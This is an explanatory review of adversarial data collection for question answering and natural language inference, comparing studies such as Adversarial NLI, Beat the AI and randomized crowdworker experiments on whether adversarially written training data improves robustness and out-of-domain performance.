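# Whether adversarially collected datasets yield more robust and general models

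## What is adversarial data collection, and what would count as success?

Adversarial data collection is a way to build datasets for language-processing models. People write examples of a task while a live model answers them, and they earn a reward when the model gets a valid example wrong. In standard data collection, people write examples of the same task without a model answering them. Researchers hope that models trained on the harder examples will rely less on superficial patterns and so perform better on unfamiliar text. Results have differed between studies, partly because the studies measured different things.

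Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and marks the span in the passage that answers it. For the best-known dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph of a Wikipedia article and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 questions. In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the large NLI datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Researchers use such data to fine-tune models, which means taking a model already trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and training it further on examples of the task.

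### Why researchers distrusted ordinary crowdsourced data

An NLI label describes the relation between two sentences, so it should not be predictable from only one of them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. The clues came from the writers' habits. Many people wrote contradictions by negating something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" predicted that label, and many wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause. Such patterns are called annotation artifacts, which are traces of how people wrote or selected the data that make it possible to predict the label without doing the task.

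Models that saw both sentences seemed to use these traces too. The strongest of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only model got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the examples the hypothesis-only model got right are also easier in other ways.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) ran a more direct test a year later in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This assumption gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". On sentence pairs where this assumption or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer, four models trained on MultiNLI mostly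 scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. MultiNLI gave them little evidence against the word-overlap assumption, since 2,158 of its training examples fit it and only 261 contradict it. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training still gets 9.5% of the word-overlap cases right.

Question-answering models had a similar weakness. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks, a model changed its correct answer, "John Elway", to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell by 13 points on the same material, and much of that drop came from mistakes unrelated to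 the added sentences.

Those models date from 2017 to 2019, and newer results differ in part. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from NLI items and tested eight large language models and a fine-tuned RoBERTa on what was left. Every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29% on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers were trying to fool a model. The one model that reasons before answering kept about as much on both. Yet the same eight language models scored 93 to 98% on intact new items written to avoid the best-known cues, so current models can evidently draw these inferences without those cues. The problem lies more with the datasets, because a model can score high on MultiNLI either by drawing inferences or by picking up on how crowdworkers write.

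Gururangan and colleagues had suggested in passing that one remedy was to run an adversarial system alongside the writers to flag overused tricks. A contest had already tried something similar. In Build It Break It, The Language Edition, "builders" submitted systems and "breakers" wrote pairs of sentences to find where those systems failed. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues adapted it from an earlier contest, Build It Break It Fix It, and described it in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) then introduced a permanent web platform where people try to fool current models and other people check the results.

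### One round of collection

The question-answering experiment in *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the procedure. A crowdworker saw a Wikipedia passage, typed a question about it and highlighted the answer. The adversary model, which the crowdworker was trying to fool, received the same passage and question and returned its own answer. If the two answers were close enough, the crowdworker tried another question, now knowing a little more about what the model could answer. Otherwise, the question went forward to checking.

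"Close enough" needs a rule. Exact match (EM), the stricter of the two usual measures, counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for shared words. Suppose the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City". Two of the model's three words are in the human answer, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the human answer are in the model's, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

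F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Exact match would score this answer as zero. Bartolo and colleagues set the threshold at a word-overlap F1 of 40%, so the model rightly wins here. "Jeff Dean" and "John Elway" share no words, so the F1 is zero and the writer wins.

The rule credits some wrong answers, and it influences what people write as well as which questions survive. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their attempt to write 100 questions on Dynabench. Asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" when the correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". That is a different film, but the F1 is again 0.8 when the article is ignored, so the platform credited the model. Ten of the 100 questions fooled the model but were not counted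 as successes. Because the model preferred short answers, the team responded by asking for things like the "full location" of a plot.

Researchers pay writers to keep them trying to fool the model. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2.00 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model, so a writer who fooled it with all five earned double the base fee.

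The same incentive rewards bad questions, since a model will also "fail" on a question that has no answer or is paired with the wrong one. Other people therefore have to check the questions. Bartolo and colleagues showed each validation and test question to three more crowdworkers and discarded it if none of them gave a matching answer. Between 83 and 88% of questions passed, depending on the adversary. They did not check the training questions individually, but they discarded all the work of writers whose questions failed the check too often. The fooling rate is the share of written examples that the model gets wrong and that people confirm as valid. On Dynabench's first four tasks, it ranged from 33% for NLI to 44% for hate speech.

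The last step is to divide the data into training, validation and test sets. Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions against each of three adversaries, then fine-tuned models on the training sets. If collection continues, researchers can keep the same adversary (static collection) or retrain it on the new data after each round (dynamic collection).

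The steps are much the same for NLI. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the writer receives a passage and a target label and tries to write a hypothesis that fits the label but misleads the model. "Adversarial training data" may or may not include examples that the model answered correctly. Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that beat the model, while Nie and colleagues trained on both kinds of example and limited only their development and test sets to confirmed errors.

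### Two methods with similar names

Adversarial filtering also uses a model to make a dataset harder, but it removes existing examples that are easy for the model instead of having people write new ones in response to it. *SWAG* (2018), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, introduced one version to reduce annotation artifacts. In that version, a program repeatedly replaces easy wrong answers with harder ones from a large pool. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) uses an algorithm called AFLite, which deletes whole examples from a finished dataset. Filtering is cheap, but it can only select from existing material, whereas a person working against a live model can try an idea, see it fail and try something else.

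Adversarial training, in most of the machine-learning literature, means something further removed. There a computer searches for a tiny change to an input, typically an image, that raises the model's error as much as possible, and the model trains on the altered input. As a formula, training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is the input, y its correct label, L the loss (the size of the model's error) and δ a change no larger than a small limit ε. The method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) finds δ by stepping repeatedly in the direction that increases the loss while staying inside that limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the common assumption behind such work, which is that people cannot see the difference between the altered input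 and the original.

That assumption fails for text, because changing one word can change the answer. Jia and Liang point out that image models fail by reacting to changes that don't affect meaning, whereas the question-answering models they tested failed by not reacting to changes that altered it substantially. Resistance to pixel noise is therefore poor evidence about what a model can learn from human-written adversarial questions.

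### Four meanings of success

The most literal goal is a model that people find harder to fool. Researchers train a model on the collected examples, have writers try to fool it, and check whether they succeed less often than before. This test is demanding because the writers can adapt, but the result depends on the writers as well as the model. When members of the Romero Diaz team worked alone, their success rate against an unchanged model rose from zero to 61% over four sessions. The rate could likewise fall because the writers are tired or less skilled.

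An easier check is to score the trained model on adversarial tests that other people wrote, perhaps against other models. If the score improves, the model has learned more than the quirks of one adversary, but what it learned may still be narrow. Kaushik and colleagues found that questions written to fool a model required numerical reasoning more often than ordinary questions did. If different writers use similar tricks, a model can improve on adversarial questions in general without improving on other questions.

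Most people who want a robust model care more about how it handles ordinary questions from sources the training data did not cover, such as biomedical papers or school textbooks. Out-of-domain tests measure this by using texts or questions from a different source than the training data. Kaushik and colleagues found that results on these tests and on adversarial tests can move in opposite directions. Training on hard examples might improve out-of-domain results if it stops a model from relying on shortcuts, or worsen them if the examples are contrived questions that few people would ask. Kiela and colleagues concede that collecting only adversarial data raises the risk of an unnatural dataset, and they recommend mixing in ordinary examples.

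Adversarial data could also be worth collecting as a test, even if training on it didn't help. Kiela and colleagues are much more confident about this use than about training. They think a model in a critical system has to handle the worst case, which an average over ordinary examples can hide. But a good test also has to be fair to models other than the one annotators were trying to fool, and a hard test may not be.

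### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can credit the adversarial method with any of these gains only if they compare it with standard collection under the same conditions. SQuAD has 87,599 training questions and each of the *Beat the AI* sets has 10,000, so a difference between models trained on them could come from dataset size rather than the collection method. The passages, writers and pay also need to match.

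Kaushik and colleagues came close to this. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool, drew on one pool of 10,000 passages, paid everyone the same base rate, and matched the number of questions taken from each passage. They also built a training set from a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions, whether or not they fooled the model. This separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) makes a similarly controlled comparison for NLI, using static, dynamic and model-free collection on the same passages.

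Some differences remain even in careful designs. The bonus is part of the adversarial method, so total pay will differ if base pay is the same. Datasets of equal size can also differ in cost. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and checking one Adversarial NLI example costs close to $1.00, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. For the price of an adversarial dataset, a team could buy roughly one and a half to two times as many ordinary examples, but studies that match only the number of examples don't test that option.

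## What did the first large study find, and what did it leave open?

Adversarial NLI was the first large dataset collected this way. Nie and colleagues built it over three rounds, mainly to get a test that would not go out of date, since people could write another round whenever models caught up. They also trained models on the new examples and concluded that the examples made models more robust and that each helped more in training than an ordinary one. Their results support the first conclusion for some kinds of inference but leave the second largely untested.

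### Three rounds of writing

After every attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label. Writers had up to five attempts per passage and target label in round 1 and up to ten in later rounds. Two other people judged each apparent model error, and a third broke ties.

| Round | Adversary model and its training data | Passages | Training examples | Fooling rate | Mean time per confirmed error |
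|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble: the same plus FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa ensemble: the same plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 100,459 | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that researchers had recast as NLI. The ensembles were sets of RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points. The system picked one model at random for each attempt, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

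The most literal goal is a model that people find harder to fool, and the fooling rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2. But several things changed at once between those rounds. Round 2 used RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, and added FEVER to the training data. Writers also had twice as many attempts, so more failed attempts could accumulate on passages the model handled well. Conditions in rounds 2 and 3 were more alike, since both used RoBERTa ensembles and allowed ten attempts. The fooling rate fell modestly, from 8.1% in round 2 to 6.9% on the Wikipedia passages of round 3. The writers' effort may also have changed, since Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder.

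Having other people check the examples mattered more as the models improved. In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, and the checkers confirmed about three-fifths of those as model errors. In rounds 2 and 3, they confirmed only about half. Without this check, a large share of the apparent model errors would have been mislabelled or debatable examples. After the disputed examples were removed, people agreed on the labels in the development and test sets about as much as they do for ordinary data. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.68 to 0.72, compared with 0.70 for SNLI.

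### What training on the data changed

Nie and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on growing mixtures of data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each round's test set, on all three together, and on the two ordinary datasets. Guessing would score 33% on the adversarial tests.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
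| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| plus FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 35.8 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 43.7 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Adding a large amount of adversarial data raised the combined adversarial score from 31.1 to 53.7, while scores on the ordinary tests, SNLI and MultiNLI, held steady. Nie and colleagues also reported the best results yet on both, ahead of an earlier 91.6 on SNLI and 90.2 on MultiNLI. However, their RoBERTa had already passed both marks before training on any adversarial examples, so the new data added at most 0.3 points.

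A model's score on each round's test rises sharply when that round's training examples are added and changes much less when other rounds' examples are added. After training on rounds 1 and 2, RoBERTa scored 20.4 on round 3, slightly worse than with neither. This is partly because the round 3 test consists of examples that a RoBERTa model trained this way had got wrong. BERT's scores are a somewhat fairer measure, since it was not the adversary in that round. Its round 3 score rose from 28.8 to 33.4 with the data from rounds 1 and 2, then to 46.1 with the data from round 3. Even these scores may understate how much the earlier rounds helped, because examples that RoBERTa had learned to answer from those rounds were less likely to end up in the round 3 test. Still, most of the measured gain came from training examples written against the same adversary, and about the same kinds of passages,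 as those in the test.

The team also excluded some writers' work entirely from the training data. RoBERTa trained on everything else scored 49.7 on those writers' test examples, four points below its overall score. Before adversarial training there was no gap (31.4 against 31.1). Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but a gap that appears only after training suggests that the model had learned a little about how particular people write. A model shown only the hypothesis also came within three points of the full model on rounds 2 and 3.

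### Were the adversarial examples worth more?

The claim of data efficiency rests mainly on an experiment that replaced ordinary training examples with adversarial ones. Nie and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, about 943,000 examples, and another on a set of the same size in which the roughly 163,000 adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones. Accuracy on the development sets was almost the same, at 93.2% and 93.3% on SNLI and 90.8% for both models on MultiNLI. On the adversarial rounds, the model trained on the mixed data scored much higher, with 73.3% against 48.0% on round 1, 42.4% against 24.8% on round 2, and 40.5% against 31.1% on round 3. A second swap, with a smaller amount of ordinary data, gave a similar result, with accuracy 0.2 points lower on SNLI and 0.5 points higher on MultiNLI.

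The swap did not lower accuracy on ordinary tests, but it is less clear that the adversarial examples kept the scores up. With nearly a million ordinary examples, the last 163,000 may have been adding almost nothing. In the second swap, RoBERTa scored only 0.7 points lower on SNLI and 1.0 lower on MultiNLI when trained on the smaller all-ordinary set instead of the full set. A useful control would have been to remove the 163,000 ordinary examples without replacing them. If accuracy had stayed at 93% and 91%, the swap would show only that the adversarial examples did no damage, not that models learn more from them. The large gains on the adversarial rounds don't establish this either, since only one of the two models had trained on examples from those rounds.

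A better argument for the data is that RoBERTa scored 86.3% on MultiNLI after training only on Adversarial NLI's 163,000 examples, with none from MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues point out that this matches BERT trained on all 943,000 ordinary examples. RoBERTa evidently learned a good deal from the adversarial examples that applies to ordinary inference. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the model, because RoBERTa reached 90.8% when trained on the ordinary data. To measure the data's efficiency, one would want to train the same RoBERTa on 163,000 new ordinary examples about the same passages, which the team had not collected.

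### Robust to what?

Wider robustness should show up on difficult tests that weren't designed to fool these models. Nie and colleagues used SNLI-Hard, which contains the SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and a set of rule-generated "stress tests" that probe particular weaknesses. Their models did far better than the models in the papers that introduced the tests. On antonyms, for example, the earlier model had scored 14.4% and the new RoBERTa scored 85.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that Adversarial NLI was particularly useful for antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation and word overlap.

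Most of that improvement came from using a better model. Adding Adversarial NLI to the training data of a RoBERTa that also trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. Scores barely changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%), word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), SNLI-Hard (84.5% to 84.7%), long inputs and misspelled words. The adversarial data therefore helped with two of the seven weaknesses, but not with word overlap, which was a major reason people distrusted ordinary NLI data. Before testing, the team tuned every model on each test's own development set, so even the two gains don't show how the models would perform on an unfamiliar test.

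RoBERTa improved on numbers and stayed the same on negation, which fits what people wrote. An expert sorted 500 development examples from each round by the kind of inference they needed, and 38% of those from round 1 required reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages. Numbers appear in 30% of round 1 hypotheses but only about 8% of MultiNLI's. Negation is no more common in the adversarial hypotheses (6 to 14%) than in MultiNLI's (16%).

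One example combines several tricks. The passage describes a 2004 horror film that remakes a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", is labeled "entailment". To get it right, a model has to do arithmetic, notice that the title refers to two films, and know that the writer was working in 2019, since the label was no longer correct in 2020.

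It is unclear how far writers moved away from numbers in later rounds, because the paper gives two figures for the share of round 3 examples that involve them, 10% in its table and 17% in its discussion. The table's average over the three rounds fits the lower figure. But *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) later reported one expert's hand annotation of all 3,200 development examples, which put the shares at 40.8%, 38.5% and 20.3% for rounds 1, 2 and 3. Since this annotation covers every development example and uses a more detailed scheme, 20% is probably the best estimate for round 3.

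Williams and colleagues describe how adversarial collection could produce such a decline by working as intended. If a model is weak on numbers, writers will find and exploit that weakness. The next adversary trains on their examples and improves, so fewer numerical tricks fool it and reach the next test set. But the share of numerical examples hardly moved in round 2, when the adversary had already trained on round 1. It halved in round 3, when the team added news, fiction and other genres, and the proportion of passages containing a number fell from 73% to 42%. The extra training data from round 2 may have contributed, but so may writers having fewer dates to work with.

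The same doubt applies to the improvement in numerical reasoning. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 72% of round 1 passages contain numbers, compared with about 16% of MultiNLI premises. People writing ordinary hypotheses about those passages might well have mentioned dates too. If so, part of the 18-point gain comes from the choice of Wikipedia and has little to do with having a model to beat.

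### How newer models score

Adversarial NLI stayed difficult for longer than many benchmarks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), only the largest version of GPT-3 did noticeably better than chance on round 3. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model three times that size still scored no more than 39.7% on round 2. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested models up to Llama 3.1 405B without fine-tuning them for the task. None exceeded 70% on round 3, even with examples in the prompt.

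By 2025, general-purpose models were well ahead of the RoBERTa model trained on the dataset. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a few worked examples and no further training (*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, 2025). It scored 79.7%, 71.5% and 67.1% on the three rounds, where RoBERTa had scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. On rounds 2 and 3, progress in general training therefore raised scores more than the 163,000 adversarial examples had raised RoBERTa's. Some of Gemini's lead could come from having memorized the dataset, which has been public for years. Madaan and colleagues found that memorization inflated scores very little in two models they had trained from scratch, but this can't rule it out for Gemini.

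When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on 10,000 SNLI examples, its SNLI score rose from 82.4% to 92.6%, but its scores on the adversarial rounds fell by 5 to 8 points. GPT-4o-mini's scores on those rounds similarly fell by 3 to 11 points. So fine-tuning on ordinary data can still make a capable model worse at hard inferences, and the original worry about such data applies to newer models too. The experiment did not include fine-tuning on Adversarial NLI, so it doesn't show whether adversarial data would have avoided the loss.

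Small models still depend on task-specific training. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had scored at chance on every round. It then reached 70.4% on round 1, 57.2% on round 2 and 55.3% on round 3. This was slightly worse than the old RoBERTa on round 1 and better on the other two.

Scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find because developers now prefer broader reasoning tests. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes reported results on individual NLI datasets as scarce. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, so its scores are best treated as a minimum for current models. The expert who annotated the development sets disagreed with 2 to 3% of the labels, so a perfect score is not quite the right target.

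### The missing comparison

None of these results isolates the effect of asking writers to fool a model. Nie and colleagues compared their data with SNLI and MultiNLI, which other teams had collected years earlier. SNLI's premises are short image captions, while nearly every passage in Adversarial NLI is longer than 20 words. The writers, pay and checking also differed. Any of these differences could make the new examples more useful, and Nie and colleagues suggest that their writers had better incentives to do careful work. If that is the reason, a team could get the same benefit by paying bonuses for good examples written without a model to fool.

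It is also unclear which part of the adversarial data was responsible for the results. The fooling rates and set sizes suggest that only about 6% of the training examples are confirmed model errors. Most of the rest are unchecked attempts that the model answered correctly. In a comparison of equal-sized samples, training on confirmed errors worked much better than training on unconfirmed examples, which left the model at chance in later rounds. But the adversarial tests also consist of confirmed errors, so training on such errors had an advantage there that it might not have on other text.

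To separate these explanations, researchers would need a randomized comparison like the one that Kaushik and colleagues later ran for question answering.

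## Does adversarial training data help on ordinary questions from new domains?

Kaushik and colleagues ran the comparison that Adversarial NLI lacked, using question answering, and found that adversarial training data mostly did not help on ordinary questions. Models trained on adversarial questions usually scored higher on other adversarial tests than models trained on standard questions, but lower on a broad set of ordinary ones. Later in 2021, a smaller randomized experiment used the same twelve outside datasets and found the reverse. The disagreement is unresolved, but differences between the two designs suggest when adversarial questions are useful.

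### How the randomized study worked

The team randomly assigned each of 741 crowdworkers to one of three jobs: trying to fool BERT, trying to fool ELECTRA (a newer model that usually beats BERT), or writing questions with no model present. If the workers had chosen their own jobs, people who enjoy puzzles might have picked the adversarial ones more often, and their questions might have been unusual even without a model to fool.

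All three groups got the same base pay, worked from the same passages and wrote five questions about each. The passages were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles that appear in *Natural Questions*, a dataset of questions people typed into Google. The team had already trained both adversary models on 23,100 examples from that dataset, which it called the original data.

The team built three sets of questions, each with the same number of questions about any given passage. The number of questions that fooled BERT varied by passage, so a set of all those questions would have differed in size and subject matter from a set of all the standard ones. If a writer fooled BERT with two of the five questions about a passage, for example, those two went into the "fooled" set. The team then drew two of the same five at random for the "random" set, whether or not they had fooled BERT. For the third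 set, it drew two at random from the five that a standard writer had produced about that passage. If no question about a passage fooled BERT, the team left the passage out of all three sets.

The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three more sets. Each BERT set had about 11,000 training questions, and each ELECTRA set had over 14,000. The team fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on every set. Within each trio, the passages and the number of questions per passage are identical, so any difference in scores must come from the questions and answers. The trios contain only passages on which somebody fooled the model. The comparison is still fair, but it is less informative about passages that are too simple to support a hard question.

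### Better on adversarial tests, worse on most others

The adversarial tests came from *Beat the AI*, whose three adversaries were BERT, RoBERTa and the older BiDAF. On the test built against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 9.1 points higher in exact match than one trained on standard questions. Different people wrote the training and test questions, about different passages and against different models, so RoBERTa had learned something more general than the weaknesses of one BERT model or the habits of one group of writers.

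Kaushik and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions from new sources using the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 competition on how well question-answering models generalize. The datasets include questions about biomedical papers (BioASQ), school textbooks (TextbookQA), film plots (DuoRC), news articles (NewsQA) and passages from English exams (RACE).

BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve test sets when trained on standard questions than when trained on questions that had fooled it. On BioASQ, it gave exactly the right answer to 35.1% of the questions after standard training and 23.5% after adversarial training, about a third fewer. Kaushik and colleagues report the same general pattern across the models they tested.

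Some of the twelve test datasets are further from the training data than others. Natural Questions supplied the study's passages, so it is a weak test of transfer to a new domain. BioASQ and TextbookQA are much better tests.

DROP was an exception, as adversarial training often gave better results on it than standard training. Its questions require a model to count, compare or do simple arithmetic with facts from a paragraph. But DROP's question writers were also working against a model, so it fits the pattern of the *Beat the AI* tests better than that of the other MRQA datasets. Its questions also overlap with the numerical ones that Kaushik and colleagues' adversarial writers favoured. Someone whose users ask many questions of this kind might reasonably want adversarial training data, but this study is a reason not to rely on it for a system that answers biomedical questions.

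### Trying to fool the model mattered more than succeeding

Models trained on the "random" sets usually did better than models trained on the "fooled" sets, even though the "random" sets included many questions that the adversary had answered correctly. So the benefit on adversarial tests can't depend on keeping only the questions that fooled the adversary. It seems to come mainly from the way people write when they are trying to beat a model, even when they fail.

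Models trained on adversarial data tended to do worse on the ordinary MRQA questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model used during collection usually lowered performance further, but adversarial data was still not the better choice overall without that filter. People trying to fool a model evidently write a different mix of questions even before any filtering.

One likely reason that questions that fooled the model are worse for training is that more of them are faulty. For a later experiment on the Dynabench platform, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a manual check of 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, and all 50 were valid. Human checkers can remove many of the faulty questions from those that fooled the model, but they won't catch every one. Another possible reason is that the questions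 that fooled the model are less varied. They concentrate on whatever one model finds difficult, while a random sample also includes the easier questions that a model will meet in ordinary use.

*Beat the AI* discarded questions that failed to fool the model, but Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that such questions are worth keeping, at least for question answering. In Adversarial NLI, however, confirmed model errors were more useful for training than other examples, although the test sets also consisted of confirmed errors.

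### A smaller experiment with the opposite result

The closest thing to a replication is *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author, Douwe Kiela, with the earlier study. It mainly tested whether a program that suggests questions could make crowdworkers faster, but it also compared standard and adversarial writing without that program. As in the earlier study, the researchers assigned workers at random, gave them passages from one pool, paid the same base rate, asked for five questions per passage and added a bonus for confirmed successes. They collected 2,000 checked questions under each condition and trained ELECTRA on them.

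ELECTRA averaged an F1 of 58.8 on the twelve MRQA datasets after training on adversarially collected data, compared with 52.0 after standard training. The adversarially trained version scored higher on all twelve, including BioASQ (66.9 against 61.5), TextbookQA (41.1 against 31.3) and RACE (44.1 against 38.1). On SQuAD and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two passages, the difference was less than a point.

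Two datasets account for over two-fifths of the total gain. The score rose from 28.1 to 43.4 on DROP, in line with what Kaushik and colleagues had found, and from 16.5 to 36.6 on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions paired with snippets from web searches. Without these two, the average gain falls from 6.8 points to 4.7, which is still a clear advantage for adversarial writing on mostly ordinary questions.

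It could partly be luck, since Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary when the same training is repeated. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports six runs per model, and RoBERTa's F1 varied considerably between them, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points on SearchQA and 3.7 on TextbookQA when it trained on all of SQuAD. The variation might well be larger with only 2,000 training questions.

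The other conditions in the experiment make luck a less convincing explanation. Some workers could ask a program to suggest a question, which they could use, edit or ignore. Within each of three pairs of conditions, the program and its way of choosing suggestions were the same, but only one group of workers was also trying to fool a model. The table shows the average F1 on the MRQA datasets for these pairs and for the unaided writers. In the last two columns, ELECTRA was also trained on 2,000 questions from SQuAD.

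| Suggestions shown to writers | Standard | Adversarial | Standard plus SQuAD | Adversarial plus SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| Most probable questions first | 53.6 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| Questions the model answers worst first | 54.3 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| Questions the model is least sure of first | 53.2 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 59.0 |

The adversarial score is higher in all eight comparisons, though in one by only 0.7 points. The comparisons with and without SQuAD share the same new questions, so the eight aren't independent. But the experiment also had twelve other adversarial conditions, in which the suggestions came from a program trained partly or wholly on earlier adversarial questions. The lowest average among all sixteen adversarial conditions, 54.5, is slightly above the highest among the four standard ones, 54.3.

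The adversarial questions also took only slightly longer to write. The median writer took 61.5 seconds per question when trying to fool a model and 57.2 seconds otherwise. In the time it took to write 2,000 adversarial questions, the standard group could have written about 2,150. Those 150 extra questions seem unlikely to close a gap of almost seven points, since adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to the standard set raised the average by only 4.1.

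### Why the two experiments might disagree

The largest difference in design is how often writers fooled the model. *Models in the Loop* used an ELECTRA model as the adversary, trained on SQuAD, the *Beat the AI* questions and a large number of machine-written questions. Only 1.86% of the adversarial questions fooled it, and a writer would have needed about 81 minutes of work, on average, for each confirmed success. The training set therefore consisted almost entirely of valid questions that were written to fool the model but did not.

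That makes it most like Kaushik and colleagues' "random" sets, which had usually trained better models than their "fooled" sets. Both experiments are compatible with the idea that trying to fool a model changes questions in useful ways, but that keeping only the questions that succeed does harm. This probably explains part of the disagreement. It can't easily explain all of it, because Kaushik and colleagues' general finding on ordinary tests was negative for adversarial data, not only for the questions that fooled the model.

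Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues point to the size of the training sets, saying that adversarial collection has shown larger benefits when data are scarce, probably because the questions are more varied. A model trained on only 2,000 questions may gain a lot from unusual wording and answers, while training on 11,000 has already covered a fair range of both. Neither team varied the size while holding everything else constant, so this remains a sensible guess.

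Passage length may also matter. Kaushik and colleagues used the first 100 words of an article, while the later experiment used passages of 100 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who has to write five difficult questions about 100 words may soon run out of natural things to ask. With a longer passage, a writer can make a question harder by asking about something further down or by connecting two separate facts. Real users ask such questions too. Again, nobody has tested this directly.

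Some other differences seem less promising as explanations. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues trained only ELECTRA, but Kaushik and colleagues had also tested it. The later team chose its final models partly by their scores on adversarial questions, which could favour models trained on such questions. But it also used ordinary SQuAD questions, and it applied the same rule to both kinds of training data. This method might somewhat exaggerate the gains on adversarial tests, but it doesn't obviously explain a gain on biomedical questions. The strength of the adversary could also have changed what people wrote, apart from its effect on how often they fooled it.

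### Adding adversarial questions to ordinary data

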